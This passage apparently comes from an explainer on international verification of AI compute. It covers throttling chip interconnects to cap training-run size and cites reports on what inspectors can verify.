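A third method limits what the chips can do. For example, inspectors could allow fast links within a group of 128 chips but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still send text to users, but it couldn't exchange gradients fast enough to join a large training run efficiently. If 600,000 chips in a fleet of a million H100s were limited this way, the ceiling for an ordinary large run would fall from 3.1 × 10^27 to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, even before inspectors examined any logs.

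How much checking is enough depends on who needs convincing. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can verify now or could verify soon. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that checking only totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the share of compute used for training, won't be enough between rival states.

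Most of the methods in Scher and Thiergart's report needed years of further research when they wrote it in 2024. They think inspectors could often make up for missing technology with more access, such as physical inspections of data centres.
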